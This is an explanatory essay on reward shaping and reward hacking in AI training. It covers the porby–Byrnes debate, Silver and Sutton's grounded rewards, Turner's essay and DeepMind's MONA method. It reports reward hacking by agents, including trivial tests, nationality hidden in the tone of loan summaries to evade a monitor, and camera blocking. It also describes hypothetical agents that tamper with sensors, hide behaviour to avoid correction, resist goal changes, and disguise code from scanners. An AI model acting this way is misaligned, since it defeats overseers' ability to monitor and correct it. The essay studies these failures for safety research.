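In practice, such a distant reward gives the robot almost nothing to learn from. Fifteen kilometers is about 20,000 steps of 75 centimeters, so a robot that stays upright on 99.9% of its steps would finish about one attempt in 490 million. At 99.99% it would finish about one in seven, but the sparse reward would give it no sign that it was getting better. In porby's view, this limits practical reinforcement learning to rewards that are not too sparse or distant, and its famous successes all had a lot of structure guiding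 them, such as a model of how the environment works.

The reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, was that this limit clearly applies only to known techniques. Future programs might build better models of the world by themselves, or shape rewards automatically for any objective, and AI systems could then find unconventional solutions to hard problems without human guidance.

porby counted these techniques as further kinds of guidance. A search with no guidance at all would need an impossibly fast computer that tries every policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, and porby's advice was never to run one. A system that explores in directions suggested by a strong language model might become superhuman too, but people could make much better guesses about where it would end up.

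Byrnes agreed about the two extremes but thought a system in between could have enough structure to learn and enough freedom to find solutions its programmers never imagined. The examples were MuZero, which learned chess through self-play, and human civilization. Someone reading MuZero's source code can predict that it will probably win, but not how. Similarly, nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons by studying the brain's wiring.

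### The common ground and the evidence

porby replied that none of this conflicted with the original argument. By the end, both accepted that:

- an agent with no guidance will not learn from a distant reward in any realistic amount of computing time;
- systems like MuZero find strategies that nobody foresaw, although their search is nowhere near trying every policy;
- the same kind of system would be more worrying in an open-ended environment than in a game.

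porby and Byrnes still differed over how reassuring the guidance was. porby argued that developers can understand the scope of a system's search without knowing its strategies. For example, nobody can predict MuZero's moves, but it is reasonable to claim that MuZero is not secretly working against its task. Byrnes asked whether that would hold for a system that could learn an open-ended model of the world and of itself. porby answered that such a system would still need guidance, but did not claim that this would limit what it could achieve.

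The experiments on exploration and self-play support the first point of agreement. MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, and untrained players of Generals.io rarely captured anything until people moved the generals closer together. When language models failed a problem every time, they learned nothing from it until they got partial credit for matching steps of a known solution.

But guidance doesn't have to come from someone who knows the solution. Go-With-Uncertainty did well on Montezuma's Revenge using a few simple rules, the ability to return to earlier states, and a novelty signal that contained nothing about keys or doors. If generic guidance is enough for a game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart, the need for guidance is a weaker limit than porby's mountain suggests.

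Some kinds of guidance make the result easier to predict than others. Credit for matching a reference solution steers a model toward that solution's route. A novelty signal only steers an agent toward unfamiliar states, and in Montezuma's Revenge the search found an undocumented bug. An observer could have guessed that it would find some exploit, but not which one.

This supports Byrnes only for games and simulators, where a surprising move has no consequences outside the program. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the closest examples of surprising solutions in an open-ended field, but OpenAI has not explained what guided the models that found them.

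### Whether dense rewards keep an agent predictable

Another LessWrong participant argued that the trouble with sparse rewards might help safety. If agents can learn only from dense rewards, those rewards will constrain the solutions they find, and developers can add terms that rule out unsafe ones. On this view, evolution is a misleading comparison. It produced humans from a very sparse reward, reproduction, but it used perhaps 10⁴⁶ to 10⁴⁸ calculations, far more than any training run, and nobody adjusted it along the way.

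Someone else asked where a dense reward would come from, and could imagine another system that estimates success in any situation. They thought its estimates would be very noisy but might be good enough. The first participant instead proposed large amounts of synthetic training data that show an AI behaving well even when people behave badly. Developers would use the data early in training, before the AI could learn to deceive them. Such examples might teach good conduct, but they don't measure an agent's progress on a hard task, so they leave much of the question about the source of the reward open.

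The hopeful argument works for a reward that a person wrote with a particular solution in mind. Machine-made rewards are a different matter:

| Source of the dense reward | Effect on the final solution |
|---|---|
| A person's description of a good gait | narrows it to gaits of that kind |
| A potential based on the agent's own value estimates | none in theory, since the best policy stays the same |
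| A novelty bonus | draws the agent toward unfamiliar states, wherever they lead |
| A search over reward functions | favors whatever worked in the practice environments |
| Reward code written by a language model | favors what its training text suggests, along with the effects of any mistakes |

Potential-based shaping is the biggest problem for the hopeful view. Suppose the robot's potential perfectly estimates its chance of reaching the summit. Every movement now earns feedback, so training is about as easy as with the toe-by-toe reward. But if the robot can reach the summit by launching itself through a flaw in the simulator, the launch also raises the estimate, and it remains as good a solution as it was under the sparse reward. The difficulty of learning from sparse rewards has been an accidental safeguard, and this kind of shaping would remove it without adding another constraint.

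Other machine-made rewards do constrain the agent, but nobody chose the constraints. People can at least read reward code before they use it, which they can't do with a reward stored in a neural network. They have to read it carefully, though, because a faulty term can look sensible, as Eureka's spin penalty did.

Another comment in the original exchange questioned whether constraints on training limit what the finished system can do. A network forced to simulate a computer processor perfectly has only one solution to learn, yet it can then run any program. Language models raise a similar problem because they get a correction for every token in their first stage of training, which is about as dense as feedback can be, but a future model might still solve a hard task if prompted to imitate an agent that can.

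### Rewards that adapt to the user

David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, whose textbook warned against putting prior knowledge into the reward, want agents to have more freedom. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that language models have mostly learned from people who judge an answer before anyone sees its consequences, and that an agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded rewards", which measure what happened afterwards. For example, a language tutor could earn reward for exam results, and a recipe assistant for the user's report that the cake was tasty.

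A single measurement would make a poor objective for a general assistant, so they sketch a way to adapt the reward to each user:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter.
2. A neural network reads the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and computes a reward from relevant measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent learns to earn that reward.
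4. The user says how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that it selects or combines the measurements better.

The design has the same two loops as the search for optimal rewards, but uses the user's satisfaction instead of a fitness score. It would need little human input per task and is close to the proposal for automatic reward shaping. The main difference is that the measurements stand in for the goal. Potential-based shaping adds rewards that cancel out, so the original objective doesn't change. In this design, nothing would cancel a reward for steps the user walks if their physical fitness got worse.

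Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that moving away from human ways of thinking could make AI harder to interpret. They also expect three safety benefits.

With a working method, an agent could notice when its behavior worries people and change it, and people could correct a bad reward gradually. For example, an agent with the goal of making paperclips would get a new reward after people showed concern, before it had used up the Earth's resources, though the authors say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Both benefits depend on people seeing the problem and on the agent not interfering with their reaction. People may not see it, as Google's training run with the misplaced penalty shows, because the model's own writing hid the problem.

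The third expected benefit is that an AI system might improve itself more slowly because real-world experience takes time. That is plausible for drug trials, but not for anything an agent can practice in simulation. The Generals.io agent, for example, played about 40 billion turns in a week.

Byrnes's central objection to the essay was that choosing flexibly among reward functions doesn't help if all of them lead to bad behavior. Suppose the network can put any positive weights on sleep and steps. Whatever the weights, an agent that can change the readings of the user's fitness tracker will earn more reward than one that has to persuade the user to exercise. User feedback can change the weights, but a user who sees excellent readings may be satisfied.

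He also expects the usual way of fixing agents to stop working eventually. Today, when developers see a boat driving in circles, they change the reward and train again. An agent that plans well enough would treat this correction as an obstacle, and might hide the behavior that would trigger it. Until then, correcting agents this way would keep producing better demonstrations, so its success would be no evidence that it would continue to work.

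### Too close to the reward, or too far from it

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers whether stopping training early could prevent an agent from exploiting its reward. It discusses a type of AI that does not exist yet, which would learn roughly the way Byrnes thinks the brain does. One process would learn how the world works. Another would adjust what the system wants, using something like the temporal difference rule, so that its evaluation of a plan matches the reward the plan would bring.

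The longer the second process runs, the more closely the system's wants match its reward function, including that function's errors. If human approval is part of the reward, the system may come to want approval by any means. In his example, it kidnaps people's families to force them to approve. This is the danger of what he calls over-sculpting.

Developers could pause the second process and let the first one continue. The system would then have goals that only partly match the reward, which creates two other problems:

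- Its goals would depend on which experiences came first, and perhaps on the random numbers used in training. Developers can at least study a reward function and ask what would score well under it, but they would have much less to go on here.
- It would have to apply its goals to situations unlike anything in its training. If it wants "human flourishing", a new technology might fit some parts of that idea and violate others. A person would consult their own moral reactions, which the system doesn't have.

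Byrnes considers the second problem the more serious one. A commenter replied that models like Claude already reason sensibly about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had already addressed this point in his essay, arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's opinions about it, so such strange cases are not really new to a language model.

He also doubts that stopping at the right moment would catch the system while its goals were still good. This would work if the intended goal were simpler than the bad ones and the system learned it first. But wanting to be honest may be no simpler than wanting not to get caught being dishonest, and the second is more closely tied to people's immediate reaction, which is annoyance. The system might also decide on its own to prevent further changes to its goals, as a person avoids cigarettes to keep from becoming addicted. That would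 be good only if its goals were already good.

This argument concerns a hypothetical system, and no experiment has tested it directly. The tests on OpenAI's o3 fit the first half, since later versions sided more with the grader than earlier ones. The grid-world agents that pressed a reset button don't fit it, because they failed to find the best behavior even for the reward they had. A good shaping method makes an agent match its reward sooner and more completely, so if the argument is right, such a method would speed up over-sculpting unless the objective itself were free of errors.

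*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes part of the safety problem to the fact that almost all reward functions depend only on visible behavior. Such a function can penalize only the lies that somebody catches, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. He thinks rewards will have to depend on what the system is thinking, although this alone would not be enough. Novelty bonuses already do, since they depend on the agent's own predictions, but he thinks they make the problem worse.

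He has in mind rewards based on the network's internal workings. Google's run shows what can go wrong with the cruder version, in which a checker reads the model's written reasoning. It seems possible that a network under enough pressure would learn to disguise its internal workings too.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

These worries assume that training makes an agent want reward, or something very close to it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it usually doesn't. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, and he explains why training is unlikely to produce one:

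1. A robot gets a reward from a person whenever it puts trash in a can.
2. Training strengthens the parts of the network that led to this, such as those that recognize trash and move the arm.
3. The robot was not thinking about its reward at the time, so training has no such thought to strengthen.
4. Later, the robot learns that a button delivers the reward, and that pressing it would make it press the button more often in future.
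5. By now it is a robot that puts trash away. Pressing the button would turn it into one that doesn't, so it has no reason to press.

Turner argues, against a common objection, that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want it. Turner's example is evolution, which selected animals for reproduction without making them care about reproduction as such. Training also selects for everything that goes along with the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward.

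He also thinks the theorems about optimal policies don't settle the matter. Many of them assume that the agent tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Cocaine would be intensely rewarding, but that alone doesn't make people take it.

Turner limited his claim in a note added in 2023, which explains that the essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. In the original, he also mentioned that an agent with many different tasks might come to think about reward more, because doing so would help on every task while a task-specific skill would help on only one. The recent hypothesis that varied training favors reward-seeking rests on the same argument. In the tests on o3, whether the late version kept its promise of honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. This falls short of Turner's definition,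 since nobody offered o3 reward without a completed task, but it is strong evidence that some models learn to care what their grader rewards.

The essay also changes how to think about intermediate rewards. Turner says most practitioners treat reward as a measure of how good an outcome is, with reward shaping as the most prominent exception. A designer who rewards a robot for moving toward the ball is trying to teach it, and doesn't value the movement itself.

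If reward mainly builds habits, the theorem about potential-based shaping is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it shows only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. A trained agent rarely has that policy, and it keeps habits from every reward it received during training. Two potentials could both leave the best policy unchanged and still produce agents with different habits. An automatic method would make many thousands of choices about which habits to build, and no person would review them.

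### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Developers could accept that an agent will exploit its reward, but limit how far ahead it learns to do so. Google DeepMind researchers developed a method of this kind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

The MONA paper distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that achieve little separately but earn a high return together. Multi-step hacks are usually harder to detect, because each action can look innocent and an early one can weaken the checks on later ones. The MONA method addresses only multi-step hacks.

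Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a formula, but it must not see what happens next. In training, the program cuts each attempt into separate steps, so a later success never reinforces an earlier action. The agent still behaves with foresight, but it comes from the overseer.

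Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping, and the mathematics resembles that of the corridor with perfect guidance. If the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, the agent needs to look only one step ahead to act optimally. They proved that if it equals the value an expert would get from that state, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation.

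Potential-based shaping keeps future rewards in the sum the agent maximizes, so the potential, good or bad, has no lasting influence on the agent's behavior. Under MONA, by contrast, the overseer's judgment permanently determines what counts as progress, even when that judgment is wrong.

#### The test environments

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both get a full test score, but the code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. The total reward is then 0.8 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors trivial tests. MONA trains the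 test-writing step on the test score alone, which is the same for both, so it doesn't favor trivial tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was asked to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. Both agents had tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

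In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher than that, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. The agent had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It called a Welsh applicant's finances favorable and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

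The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. In this case, the reward for a correct decision apparently taught the model to pass the information on, and the penalty contributed little. This changes how the result compares with Google's later training run.

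The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Pushing in one box, as intended, earns 0.9 if it takes 10 steps. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes earns 1.75 if it takes 25 steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but MONA agents did not. In a separate test, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop.

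All three are small, and the researchers designed each one to contain a multi-step hack. The results show that the mechanism works against the kind of hack it was meant to prevent, but they don't show how often real training produces such hacks.

#### Approval that depends on outcomes

In all three environments, the ordinary agents received the same rewards for individual steps as the MONA agents. Scoring each step therefore did not prevent the hacking, because ordinary training still credited earlier steps with later rewards. With process rewards in general, a judge's approval of every step gives little protection if the agent also learns which acceptable-looking steps lead to a high final score.

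The most important experiment for automatic shaping changed the source of the approval. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each loan summary, and the result served as approval for that summary. Training was still myopic, but the hacking came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen model toward the decision that matched the nationality.

Math-Shepherd scores steps in much the same way, and TRACE and SCALE also take their credit from the correct answer or the final outcome. Outcomes are the cheapest source of automatic guidance, since nobody has to label anything, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude this source for the same reason. They rank the ways to build approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

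1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts whether it would help the agent finish.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the judgment.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts as approval.
5. The agent itself finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The program uses the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

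The language model experiments used the second kind, and another language model supplied most of it. So approval can be automated, but only if the judge already understands something about the task. Progressive point matching comes fairly close, since its judge compares each segment with a solved example, but most of its training runs also rewarded the final answer.

#### The cost and the later evidence

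Professional Go players thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, so an overseer with their knowledge would have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. The method removes excellent strategies that people can't understand along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

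The MONA paper lists other limits too. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that stores the expected test answers. Someone has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. An agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Its underlying model might also have long-term goals from elsewhere, since MONA only stops reinforcement learning from rewarding them. The link between short sight and safety is not strict either. In one small decision problem constructed for the paper, an agent that looked one step ahead got a return of 91 and one that looked two steps ahead got −91.

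The quality of the approval also matters. In Camera Dropbox, an agent with poor approval had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but the hacking returned if it looked too far ahead. Even with quite noisy approval, it did the task properly over a range of distances in between. That range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer wouldn't normally know how many steps the next hack needs.

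The later evidence on MONA is thin. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data and confirmed the main difference between MONA and ordinary training. After ordinary training with a neural network, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it hacked in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that had learned to predict intended and hacking behavior. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

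Heath's experiments are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. He trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly did one run per setting. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. His classifiers also needed examples of the hack, which gives up part of MONA's main attraction, that the overseer would not have to recognize the hack.

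Byrnes considers MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most capable AI will probably need long-term goals, but he thinks this is bad news. He also noticed that two groups at the same company had described AI systems using effective strategies that people don't understand, one as a benefit and the other as a danger.

Much of that disagreement depends on how precisely people can state the objective. In Go, the rules define winning perfectly, so a winning move is good even if no one understands it. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with an agent that is rewarded for profit and discovers it can make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner on its outgoing code would probably catch the first attempts. If the developers then trained the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer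 recognized it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward, because the overseer would not see it as progress, even if they had never thought of ransomware.
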